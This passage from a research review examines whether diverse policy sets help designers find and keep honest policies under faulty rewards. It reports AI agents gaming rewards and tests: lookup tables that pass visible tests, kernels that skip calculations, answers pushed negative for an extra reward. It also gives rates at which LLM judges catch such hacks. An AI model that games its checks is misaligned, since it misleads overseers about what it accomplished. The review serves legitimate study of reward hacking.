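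$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\mathrm{mean}}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\bigr]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\mathrm{mean}}\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\bigr].$$

The first term is small when the corrected reward agrees with the person's choices. The second penalises any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The third penalises changes to the better run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, so correcting the worse run incurs a smaller penalty. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over time, in case the proxy has faults of another kind.

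Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and on the tomato-watering gridworld that Nilsen used. After two updates, it did substantially better than all five competing methods in three of the four tasks and matched the best of them in traffic. One competitor kept the policy close to the reference and collected no new preferences, and another learned a reward from scratch. The repaired rewards led to policies that outperformed the reference in all four tasks.

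The preferences came from a simulation that used the intended reward, and each result is an average over only three seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference, but the proof assumes the person never makes a mistake. The repair could also be incomplete, since performance in the insulin task eventually got worse when they trained for longer on the final reward.

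Advocates of diversity can claim some of this success, because the method finds faults by comparing two policies that behave differently. A competing method also learned a correction but compared only runs of its own current policy, and it did not find a good enough correction even after many preferences. The second policy could be a poor one. In the tomato world, the reference policy had learned to water only some of the plants, and the method still matched or beat its competitors when the reference was a randomly initialised network. Such a policy could score far too low on the proxy to pass a near-optimality threshold, so SMERL and DOMiNO would not keep it.

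## Whether the policies differ where the reward is wrong

A customer can discover that the reward lacks a penalty for crossing the lawn by comparing two delivery robots, but only if one of them stays off the grass. Similarly, keeping several policies as insurance helps only if at least one of them behaves well where the reward is wrong.

A set of policies can behave alike where the reward is wrong for two reasons. The diversity measure may leave out the behaviour that is wrongly rewarded, so training does nothing to make the policies differ in it. Or the exploit may be so easy and so well rewarded that every policy learns it, however much they differ in other ways.

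### Descriptors chosen by hand

A designer who writes the behaviour descriptor decides what kind of variety to produce. *Quality-Similar Diversity via Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an advantage. With a general-purpose measure, nobody knows what variety to expect until training ends, and someone who wants a robot to walk in different ways has no use for different hand gestures. The method accepts any measurement of a complete run, such as how often a player fires in an Atari game. A single number for the whole run does not show which actions to change, so the algorithm treats it like a reward and estimates how much each action raised or lowered it.

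Wu and colleagues also compare only policies that score about equally well. They divide the range of scores into ten bands and add up the diversity within each:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\mathrm{Div}(\Pi_m),$$

where $\Pi_m$ contains the policies in band $m$ and $\mathrm{Div}$ is the average distance between their descriptors. A beginner and a master play a game differently, but that difference adds nothing to the total. This suits the search for faults in a reward, because policies with nearly equal scores make the most informative comparisons.

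A hand-made descriptor covers only what the designer thought to measure. Nilsen's objection to counting watered plants also applies here: a designer who can measure something important could put it in the reward instead. But it is easier to list what might matter than to decide how much it matters. A designer may suspect that the customer cares about grass without knowing whether the penalty for crossing it should be 2 points or 30. The designer can add the share of time on grass to the descriptor without choosing a penalty, and the customer can then judge both routes that cross the grass and routes that avoid it.

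Hand-made descriptors are therefore most useful when the reward gives a known consideration the wrong weight, and much less useful when nobody has thought of the consideration. If the descriptor records only grass and route length, the algorithm may return ten policies that take different routes but all throw the parcel over the gate. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which concerns computer-generated sounds, makes a similar criticism of hand-made descriptors and adds that descriptors based on trained classifiers can inherit biases from their training data.

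A language model could suggest measurements that the designer overlooked. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for a descriptor written as code. It also asks for four relevant moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and for functions that extract information at those moments. For the delivery robot, a language model might well propose recording how hard the parcel lands. But it would probably still choose measurements that look relevant to the task, and these may not reveal an unexpected fault.

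### Descriptors that record everything

If the designer cannot guess where the fault lies and so records everything, irrelevant differences can hide the important one.

Suppose a descriptor has 100 yes-or-no measurements. One records whether the robot crosses the lawn, and the other 99 record trivial details that vary at random. Two policies will differ on about 49.5 of the trivial measurements, with a standard deviation of about 5. A difference on the lawn adds only 1 to the total, so it will have almost no effect on which policies an algorithm picks when it looks for ones that are far apart. This is roughly what happened in Tomato Watering when the descriptor listed all 100 moves and every policy ended up tampering.

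A better summary of the run can reduce this problem. Feiden, Paparella and Garcke (2024), in *Generalizing Diversity with the Signature Transform*, use a mathematical tool that turns a path into a list of numbers. Some of these numbers record how far the path moves along each coordinate. Others record the order of the movements. For two coordinates $i$ and $j$, one such number is

$$s_{ij}=\iint_{0<u_1<u_2<1}\dot X^{i}(u_1)\,\dot X^{j}(u_2)\,du_1\,du_2,$$

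where $\dot X^{i}$ is the rate of change of coordinate $i$, and time runs from 0 to 1. The integral multiplies each movement along $i$ by every later movement along $j$ and adds up the products.

Suppose one robot drives a metre east and then a metre north. All its eastward movement comes first, so its east-north number is 1 and its north-east number is 0. A robot that drives the same distances but goes north first has these two numbers swapped. Both finish in the same place, so a descriptor based on final position would be the same for both.

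Feiden and colleagues tested the signature on CartPole, a simple task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The four state measurements and time gave five coordinates, and the signature used combinations of up to three of them, for a total of $5+25+125=155$ numbers. For comparison, they evolved another population whose descriptor held only the cart's final position and the pole's final angle. Both archives had room for 625 policies.

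They then tested the policies in 400 versions of the task with different gravity and pole lengths, and recorded the best policy's score in each version, out of a maximum of 500. They also tested 48 agents trained with four ordinary algorithms and no diversity reward.

| Population | Number of policies | Average of the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Varied by final position and angle | 612 | 146.6 |
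| Varied by signature | 127 | 255.5 |
| Ordinary agents | 48 | 253.6 |

The signature population was much more robust than the larger one, although the usual quality diversity score ranked the larger one higher. That score was also a poor guide in the 100 generated mazes. But the ordinary agents did about as well as the signature population, perhaps partly because they came from four different algorithms. Feiden and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal. CartPole also has few irrelevant details to record, so it is an easy case for a descriptor that records everything.

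Another general-purpose descriptor uses the occupancy measure. Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, divide the possible states and actions into bins and record what share of a run falls in each. They tested this on a simple walking task and three tasks involving mazes or a trap, all simulated. It was competitive with descriptors designed for each task. It beat the next best general-purpose descriptor on one task and matched it on the other three.

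These results show that a designer can sometimes benefit from variety without knowing which kind to ask for. But Feiden and Garcke measured success by the best score in each archive, which tests whether the search escapes dead ends, not whether it avoids exploits. They also warn that diversity may not help if the descriptor does not reflect the obstacles in the environment.

The occupancy measure also discards the order of events. Suppose one robot rings the doorbell and then puts down the parcel, while another does the reverse. If the recorded state doesn't include what the robot has already done, the two may have the same occupancy measure. A customer who wants to take the parcel by hand would care about the difference, and a signature could record it.

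### Descriptors learned from the policies

An algorithm can also start from a detailed record and work out which differences to keep. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis summarise each policy's occupancy measure with a long list of features, $\psi^{\pi}$, and convert it to a short descriptor:

$$\mathrm{desc}(\pi)=A\psi^{\pi}+b.$$

The algorithm chooses the matrix $A$ with a version of *principal component analysis*, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. It recalculates $A$ and $b$ as the search finds new policies, so the descriptor can change.

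This method removes much of the trivial variation, but it may also remove the difference that matters. If only two policies in a thousand avoid the lawn, whether a policy avoids it accounts for very little of the variation between policies, so the short descriptor may leave it out.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also give high-scoring policies more influence over the descriptor. This is sensible when the reward is sound, because it stops the descriptor from concentrating on the many ways a bad robot can fall over, but it could work against the intended behaviour when the reward is faulty. In Nilsen's Rocks and Diamonds world, a cheating policy could earn up to 300 points and a good non-cheating one about 93. If influence were proportional to score, the non-cheating policy would have less than a third of the influence of the best cheating policy, and the descriptor would tend to record how the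 cheating policies differ from one another.

### Descriptors learned from people

People often notice a difference that they would not have thought to list. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use this to teach an algorithm which differences matter. The algorithm presents a judge with three solutions and asks which of the last two is more like the first. It then adjusts the descriptor to agree with the answer by minimising

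$$\mathcal L=\max\bigl(0,\ m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\bigr).$$

Here $z_1$ is the descriptor of the first solution, $z_2$ is that of the solution the judge considered more similar to it, and $z_3$ is that of the other solution. $D$ is the distance between two descriptors, and $m$ is a margin.

Suppose the customer says that a route across the lawn is more like another lawn route than like a pavement route. If the current descriptor puts the first lawn route 3 away from the second and 2 away from the pavement route, then with a margin of 1 the loss is $1+3-2=2$. Training changes the descriptor until the first lawn route is at least 1 closer to the second than to the pavement route. The customer doesn't have to mention grass or decide how many points it is worth.

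Ding and colleagues ask for new judgements as the search progresses. The first solutions are random and mostly poor, so a descriptor based only on them may miss the differences between good solutions.

The experiments used a robot arm that had to reach many positions and a robot that had to reach different parts of a maze. The table shows the percentage of positions that each method found at any point in the search, and the percentage that its final archive still covered. "Automatic compression" refers to AURORA, a method that learns a descriptor from data about the solutions, without human feedback.

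| Source of the descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic compression (best of four versions) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |
| Judgements at the start only | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| Judgements throughout the search | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| True position | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

When it received judgements throughout, the search found nearly as many positions as it did when it used the true position as its descriptor. In the maze, though, its final archive kept only about half of them. The search could likewise find an honest policy and then discard it because the learned descriptor puts it in the same cell as a higher-scoring policy that cheats.

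In these two tests, a program made the judgements by comparing the true positions. The tests therefore show that an algorithm can use comparisons to learn a measure that the judge already uses, but not that a person would notice an unexpected fault. A customer who watches the robots as dots on a map may group the routes by length and never consider the grass. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that descriptors learned from feedback match human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone, but that result also depends on the judge noticing what matters.

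### Different words or different methods

The same problem arises in another form with language models. The simplest measure of variety compares the wording of two answers, as one version of Hu and colleagues' bonus does, but a model can express the same solution or the same exploit in many ways. For example, two programs that quit immediately without solving anything may have no line of code in common.

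Comparing the meaning of answers instead of their wording helps with paraphrases, and a designer could do this with a second model that converts answers into points and places similar meanings close together. This may still not be enough, because a model that guesses "1" and then "17" on a mathematical problem has used the same method for both answers, even though they mean different things. To find out whether the model is exploiting the reward, a measure would have to compare how it reached its answers. The other version of Hu and colleagues' bonus, which compares the formulas in each answer, is closer to this, although a model could presumably learn to add irrelevant formulas.

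Ding and colleagues' experiments with an image generator, which turns random noise into pictures, show how little superficial variation can achieve. Choosing noise inputs that were far apart barely increased the average distance between pictures, from 0.405 to 0.412. Searching with a descriptor based on human judgements of similarity raised it to 0.517. The same model supplied the judgements during the search and measured the distances afterwards, which favours the method. But in a blind study, people rated the method's pictures as more varied in 67 per cent of responses, and the ordinary generator's in 25 per cent.

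### How a common cause changes the odds

Even with a good descriptor, all the policies may learn the same exploit. The chance of this depends on how often each policy hacks the reward and on whether policies tend to hack it when the others do.

Suppose a designer trains ten policies and each one hacks the reward with probability 0.9. If they do so independently, the chance that at least one is honest is

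$$1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65.$$

Now suppose that with probability 0.8 the exploit is so easy to find that all ten policies learn it. Otherwise, each policy hacks with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The probability that any particular policy hacks is still $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$, but the chance of at least one honest policy falls to

$$0.2\times(1-0.5^{10})\approx0.20.$$

Training more policies helps much less in this case.

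| Chance of at least one honest policy | 3 policies | 10 policies | 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Common cause | 17.5% | 20% | 20% |

With a common cause, three policies give most of the possible benefit, and adding more cannot raise the chance above 20 per cent. A designer who knew only that nine in ten policies hack the reward could not tell which row applied.

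Training for diversity could also do better than independence. If the descriptor records time on grass, the algorithm can fill every set of ten with nine lawn routes and one pavement route. A policy picked at random still crosses the lawn with probability 0.9, but every set contains one that doesn't. Diversity training is therefore most valuable when it makes the policies avoid one another's faults, which depends on what the descriptor records.

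### Policies that match in training and differ afterwards

Many solutions often fit the training data equally well, and the network's random starting values may determine which one training returns. Machine learning researchers call this *underspecification*. It can be useful to a designer who wants variety, but it also means that policies that look identical in training can differ in ways that matter when conditions change.

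In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate an expert policy in a simulated taxi task, using the same data and varying only the random seed. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then compared every state that each policy could reach, and what it did there, using a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a complete description of the task. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

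The 82 policies did not all use their inputs in the same way. For example, some were more sensitive to the fuel level and others to the taxi's position. Researchers call it the *Rashomon effect* when models make the same decisions but differ internally.

Gross and colleagues tested five of these policies on more jobs than the expert had been trained to complete. The table gives each policy's probability of finishing them all.

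| | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy 2 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Policy 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy 4 | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Policy 5 | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 87.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With seven jobs, the five policies always succeeded when they voted on each action, although three of them usually or always failed alone. They probably made mistakes at different points, so the others could outvote them. With eight jobs, the vote always failed, and picking a policy at random would have been slightly better.

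When Gross and colleagues let the taxi take any action that at least one of the five policies would choose, the model checker found a way to complete up to ten jobs every time. It needed a complete description of the changed task, so a designer without one could not follow the same procedure.

These results are a problem for advocates of behavioural diversity, because a descriptor of behaviour during training would give all five policies the same value. MAP-Elites would therefore put them in one cell and keep only one policy. A person who watched them do five jobs would also see no difference. The designer had to change the task to discover that policy 2 was better than policy 3.

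The experiment used only one task, and its policies copied an expert without receiving any reward, so it is not direct evidence about faulty rewards. If the expert had used an exploit, the 82 policies that matched its success would probably have learned it too, and a vote among them would have approved it.

### When different models learn the same exploit

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of a common cause in language models. They study training that combines a main reward for correctness with an extra reward for something easier, such as a short answer. In their theory, a model can aim for either reward. An attempt at a short answer always earns the extra reward, and is also correct with probability $\eta$. An attempt at a correct answer earns both rewards with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns only the main reward with probability $\rho$.

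Suppose each reward is worth half a point, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9. Aiming for a short answer earns half a point for brevity and another half-point 10 per cent of the time, an average of 0.55. Aiming for a correct answer succeeds 91 per cent of the time but is rarely short, so it earns an average of only 0.505. In general, the difference is

$$\tfrac12(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

The shortcut therefore pays more whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, even if it usually gives the wrong answer.

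Li and colleagues prove that when the reward strongly favours one shortcut, GRPO, the training method that compares each answer with others in its group, moves a policy from any starting point towards always taking that shortcut. In one of their calculations, the policy initially aimed for correct answers nine times as often as short ones and still ended with the shortcut. Training ten policies from different starting points may therefore produce the same behaviour in all ten. The proof uses a simplified model of training that averages out the randomness, and it does not include a diversity bonus.

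The researchers then trained real language models with a deliberately faulty reward. In one experiment, a model earned the extra reward whenever its final answer was negative, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5 per cent of the problems. The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models.

| Training | Negative answers, smaller model | pass@4, smaller model | Negative answers, larger model | pass@4, larger model |
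|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 3.6% | 48.1% | 3.9% | 63.4% |
| Equal weight on both rewards | 99.9% | 2.6% | 100% | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% negative answers | 99.9% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 61.6% |

When the rewards were weighted equally, both Qwen models learned to make almost every answer negative. Models from the Llama family also learned to favour negative answers, and their accuracy also collapsed. Several other ways of combining the rewards produced the same exploit in both Qwen models. So a designer who trained different models, or used slightly different training methods, could still get a set of policies that all exploited the reward in the same way.

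The common cause does not always affect every model. In the last row of the table, reducing the weight on negative answers protected the larger model but not the smaller one, so a set containing both would have included one that solved the problems honestly. Varying the reward, as in Tang and colleagues' reward randomisation, may therefore protect a set better than varying the random seed. But these experiments did not train sets of policies to be diverse, so they cannot show whether a diversity bonus would have prevented the collapse. A bonus for varied wording probably would not have, because a model can write "the answer is −3" in many ways.

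### Reward models can share errors too

Pessimistic ensembles also depend on differences among their reward models, because they offer little protection when all the models overrate the same bad answer. Li and colleagues cite Eisenstein and others, who found that the reward models in an ensemble share systematic errors, so ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Shared training is probably one reason reward models make the same errors. Five models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same human preferences have most of their training in common, even if their random seeds differ. If all five learn that people prefer long answers, for instance, none will lower the score of an answer whose only merit is its length.

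The calculation for ten policies is almost the same for reward models. Suppose each of five reward models overrates a particular exploit with probability 0.9. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 59 per cent of the time. If the errors have the same common cause as in the earlier example, the figure rises to about 81 per cent. Shared errors are therefore an argument against relying on sets of reward models as well as sets of policies. A designer worried about them would want reward models with different data or different pretraining, just as an advocate of diversity would want policies that do not all learn from the same source.

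### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could plant faults in rewards and measure how often diverse sets of policies contain an honest one. They would then know the exploit and could check every policy for it, while keeping that information out of training.

Suitable test environments already exist. The tomato-watering task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses several of the same small worlds and trains agents on separate "Safe" and "Full" versions. A similar comparison would be useful here, because training on a version without the exploit would show whether the agents can learn the intended task at all. The simulations of Pan and colleagues offer more complicated tasks, such as traffic control. For language models, the Terminal-Wrench collection used by Belenky and colleagues contains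 331 environments with hackable rewards.

For each fault, the researchers would train many sets of ten policies and record the share of sets with at least one policy that both avoids the exploit and does the intended task well. The second condition rules out a robot that avoids the lawn by never leaving the depot. To separate the effect of diversity from the effect of having ten attempts, they would also need to train sets of ten with the same amount of computation but no diversity reward.

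The results would also show whether the policies fail together. Let $h$ be the share of all policies that hack the reward. If the policies in a set of $n$ are independent, the share of sets with an honest policy should be about

$$1-h^{n}.$$

A figure much lower than independence predicts would point to a common cause, while a much higher one would mean that training for diversity makes the policies avoid one another's faults. With $h$ at 0.9 and 20 sets of ten policies, about 13 sets should contain an honest policy under independence, and about 4 under the common cause in the earlier example. Twenty sets would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases, but not to detect small effects.

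The choice of faults matters as much as the number of sets. If the same person plants the fault and writes the descriptor, the descriptor may happen to record exactly what is needed to reveal the fault. One team should therefore plant the faults, and another team that doesn't know the faults should choose the descriptors. The faults should include both wrong weights on known considerations and considerations missing from the reward, because hand-made descriptors probably help more with wrong weights.

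The agents should also vary in ability. Pan and colleagues found that as agents become more capable, they can cross thresholds where their behaviour changes suddenly and the intended reward drops sharply. A test that used only small networks could overstate how much diversity helps, because those networks may be too weak to exploit the flawed reward.

Nilsen's populations are the closest existing evidence. At one extreme all of them kept an ideal honest policy, and at the other none kept any honest policy, but the two cases differed in both the descriptor and the ease of tampering. An experiment that varied these two factors separately in the same environment could show how much each contributed to the difference.

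## Whether the intended behaviour stays in the set and can be picked out

Even if training produces an honest policy, the designer may not end up with it. The algorithm may discard the policy because it scores too low on the proxy reward, or the designer may pick a different one from the set.

### How a threshold removes the intended policy

In Nilsen's Rocks and Diamonds world, good honest play earns about 93 points. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, a policy that earns 93 stays in the set only if

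$$0.9\,J^{*}\le 93,\qquad\text{so}\qquad J^{*}\le 103.3 .$$

Honest play earns at most 1 point per step, whereas tampering can earn 4. An agent therefore needs to tamper at the full rate for only 26 of the run's 100 steps to earn 104 points, which puts honest play below the threshold. If a policy reaches the maximum of 300 points, the designer would have to lower $\alpha$ to 0.31 to keep the honest policy in the set. In Tomato Watering, where honest play earns about 15 of a possible 54 points, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.28.

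In general, the intended policy stays in the set only if the best exploit earns at most $1/\alpha$ times as much reward as the intended policy. This limit is about 1.11 times as much when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and twice as much when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

The threshold can also move during training, because DOMiNO uses its first policy's score as its estimate of $J^{*}$. While that policy earns 93 without tampering, the threshold is about 84 and the other non-tampering policies stay above it. If the first policy then learns to tamper and scores 150, the threshold rises to 135 and every non-tampering policy falls below it. The algorithm then gives the task reward more weight when it trains those policies. Because the task reward favours tampering, the set can lose all its non-tampering policies.

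A designer could avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance. If a person or a trusted controller earns 90 points on the task, the designer could keep every policy that earns at least 80, and no exploit could raise that threshold. This needs a trusted example, as some of the cautious methods do, but it uses only the example's score, so the policies can still behave differently from it.

### SMERL's condition when the reward is wrong

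For a faulty reward, Kumar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the intended behaviour is near-optimal on the proxy. If $J$ is the value on the proxy, $\pi^{*}$ the best policy on the proxy and $\pi^{\dagger}$ the best policy on the intended reward, this means

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi^{\dagger})\le\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 10, the delivery robot's pavement route qualifies but handing over the parcel does not. In Rocks and Diamonds, $\varepsilon$ would have to be as large as 207.

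This condition doesn't depend on how much harm an exploit does. If the customer deducted 3,000 points instead of 30 for crossing the lawn, the pavement route would still score only 3 points less on the proxy and stay in the set. A much less harmful exploit that scored 20 points more than the pavement route on the proxy would push that route out of the set. So to choose $\varepsilon$, a designer has to guess how much an unknown exploit will add to the proxy score, rather than decide how much harm is tolerable.

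Studies of reward hacking often report a different number. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the signed proxy gap of a single policy as

$$g(\pi)=J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{intended}}(\pi).$$

If the customer deducts 30 points for the lawn, the lawn route has a gap of $100-70=30$ and the pavement route has a gap of zero, but their proxy scores differ by only 3. A large signed gap therefore shows that the proxy overrates a policy, but not that a policy with the intended behaviour would have a much lower proxy score. The paper also warns that the gap changes with the units of the proxy, so comparing it across unrelated benchmarks requires calibration.

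### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites does not compare a policy with the best one overall. The intended policy stays in the archive if it scores at least as well as every other policy in its own cell, $c$:

$$J(\pi^{\dagger})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in c}J(\pi).$$

A cheating policy that earns 300 points does not displace an honest policy in a different cell, which is how ideal honest policies stayed in the set in Rocks and Diamonds. This protection fails if an exploit shares a cell with honest behaviour.

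The drawback is a larger set with weaker members. Cully and colleagues' map held about 13,000 gaits for their six-legged robot. If a person needed one minute to judge each gait, the whole map would take about 217 hours, compared with ten minutes for a set of ten policies. A million training trials divided among 13,000 kinds of behaviour would also leave only about 77 for each, though improvements in one kind can spread to others. A policy with the intended behaviour may therefore stay in the archive but perform too poorly to use.

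Combining the two rules would reduce this drawback. The algorithm could keep the best policy in each cell, provided it reaches a fixed minimum score based on what the intended behaviour earns. That would remove the gaits that barely move, and an exploit with a very high score would still affect only its own cell.

### How far exploits outscore honest work

Pan and colleagues made the earliest systematic measurements. In four of the five cases where the intended reward fell, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, while the proxy reward rose quickly. A threshold tied to the best score is badly suited to such jumps because the threshold rises at the same moment.

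In some of their other tests, the proxy reward barely changed. For example, when the researchers let a traffic controller choose its acceleration in finer steps, the intended reward fell but the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. If training had produced both the better and the worse behaviour, a threshold on the proxy reward would probably have kept both.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies for a cleaning robot on 20 random layouts. One conceals the dirt it stands on, and the other takes dirt to a bin. They earn 24.0 and 23.9 on the proxy, but 0 and 3.6 on the intended reward. The experiment shows that the two policies can earn nearly the same proxy reward, but because neither was trained, it doesn't show which one an agent would learn.

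Ties are common when the reward is pass or fail. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection that Belenky and colleagues used for their detector. To build it, the researchers told language-model agents to look for ways to pass the automatic checks on 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work, and ran more than 40,000 trials. They confirmed that 331 of the tasks were hackable and released 3,632 hacks, along with 2,352 honest solutions from agents that had not been told to do this. The checks passed both the hacks and the honest solutions, so any threshold would keep both.

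In other tasks, honest work scores far lower. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. In one task, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a computer can run. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of them and none of the hidden ones. A threshold of 0.9 would require a score of 87 per cent on the visible tests, which would exclude the genuine compiler.

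A finished compiler would have passed every test, as the researchers' own reference program does. The lookup table therefore scores higher than honest programs on the visible tests only when those programs are unfinished. But a search needs to keep unfinished programs to improve them, like Lehman and Stanley's stepping stones.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, the agents wrote code for each feature separately, and the features failed to work together. One database program written this way passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. A correct database would also pass all the visible tests, so it would stay in the set.

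*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants optional shortcuts in data-analysis tasks that improve an agent's score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task the correct labels are coin flips, so honest accuracy is about 50 per cent. Hacked solutions typically scored 25 percentage points higher on the public test than on the hidden one, or about 75 per cent on the public test. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore exclude the honest answer, which is that the data contain no pattern.

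| Task | Proxy score of the faulty solution | Proxy score of honest work | Honest score as a share | Stays at $\alpha=0.9$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable computer tasks | pass | pass | 100% | Yes |
| Database program | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Cleaning gridworld | 24.0 | 23.9 | over 99% | Yes |
| Coin-flip labels | about 75% | about 50% | 67% | No |
| Compiler, unfinished | 97% | 53% | 55% | No |
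| Rocks and Diamonds | 300 | 93 | 31% | No |
| Tomato Watering | 54 | about 15 | 28% | No |

Researchers designed or selected most of these tasks to study hacking, so the table can't show how common each case is. It does suggest that a threshold keeps honest work in the set when the score has a ceiling the agent can reach honestly. Honest work drops out when the agent can't yet do the task well, or when an exploit can score higher than any honest work could.

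Speed is a score of the second kind. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had language models write faster kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Some kernels gained speed by skipping part of the calculation. The reported speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times as large if the researchers had not removed the kernels that cheated. An honest kernel would score only 53 per cent as much as a cheating one that ran 1.9 times as fast.

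METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found an even larger effect when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the model completes half of tasks that take a human about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers neither estimate robust, and the figures describe one model's overall ability, not the scores of two policies on one task.

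Greater ability can widen or narrow the gap. Pan and colleagues' larger networks often hacked more, whereas Zhao and colleagues' stronger models had smaller differences between visible and hidden scores. A likely reason is that only stronger models could solve the programming tasks as intended, while in the motorway task the exploit was harder than the intended behaviour.

### Honest runs are often there to be kept

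A set may contain honest policies even when hacking is common. The judges in Prasad and colleagues' study classified 57 per cent of runs as hacks. In the task where agents hacked most often, the figure was 82.5 per cent. If ten runs of that task were independent, the chance of at least one honest run would be

$$1-0.825^{10}\approx0.85 .$$

The real chance could be lower, because the runs may share a cause. But the researchers found that the same agent sometimes hacked and sometimes didn't on tasks with the same structure. In this task the shortcut gives more accurate public predictions than any honest method can, so choosing the set by public score would tend to exclude the honest run after training had produced it.

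The share of honest solutions also depends on the model. When Bercovich and colleagues told agents to look for exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 still produced 1,027 honest solutions and 1,119 hacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 38 honest solutions and 1,495 hacks. Runs from several models are therefore probably a better source of honest solutions than repeated runs of one model that usually hacks.

### Why the proxy cannot make the choice

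SMERL's agent chooses a policy by its return in the new conditions. This works for a robot with a failed motor, because the robot's speed still shows which policy is best. If the reward itself is wrong, the same procedure picks the lawn route.

In Zhao and colleagues' compiler task, the search program AIDE had both the genuine compiler and the lookup table among its candidates. It selected the lookup table because the table passed more of the visible tests. Keeping the genuine compiler among the candidates didn't help, because the final selection used the same faulty measure as the search. When the reward is in doubt, the selection step needs information from outside the proxy.

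### Inspecting the policies one by one

One way to choose a policy is to go down the list from the highest proxy reward until one passes inspection, as in the Oslo group's method. Hari and colleagues did something similar with a public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed the correctness tests. If the reviewer found that the kernel cheated, they moved on to the next fastest.

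The weakness of this method is that every exploit above the honest policy gets a chance to slip through. Suppose $m$ exploits outscore the honest policy, the reviewer catches each with probability $d$, and the reviewer wrongly rejects an honest policy 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the review ends with the honest policy with probability

$$0.95\,d^{\,m}.$$

Bercovich and colleagues provide realistic values for $d$. Their language-model judge caught 82 per cent of hacks when given the agent's full reasoning, with false alarms on 5 per cent of honest runs. It caught 44 per cent when given only the agent's commands and their results.

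| Exploits that outscore the honest policy | Honest policy chosen, reasoning visible | Honest policy chosen, actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 42% |
| 3 | 53% | 8% |
| 10 | 14% | under 0.1% |

If all ten exploits use the same trick, a reviewer who recognises it will reject them all, and the result is close to the first row. Hari and colleagues observed that once an agent had cheated, its later attempts tended to use the same exploit. A set trained for diversity may instead contain ten different tricks, which makes it harder to review, a drawback that advocates of diversity need to take into account.

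A better rule is to use the proxy only to exclude useless policies, then review all the others and keep the least suspicious. The reviewer still has to be good at comparing them. Belenky and colleagues trained a detector without the agents' reasoning. Given a hack and an honest run of the same task, it rated the hack as more suspicious only about 72 per cent of the time. The hacks it missed mostly involved ordinary commands for looking through files, which honest agents also use.

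### How well people can choose

Most of this evidence concerns automatic judges. People might do better, because they know what they want from the task. Anyone who opened the lookup-table program would see that it wasn't a compiler. About 62 per cent of the hacks in Terminal Wrench are similar, in that they pass the tests but contain no real logic. Others use a very simple method that happens to pass, which a person could easily mistake for a reasonable shortcut. These simple-method hacks were among the types on which the automatic judge's accuracy fell most after a language model removed mentions of hacking from the agents' reasoning.

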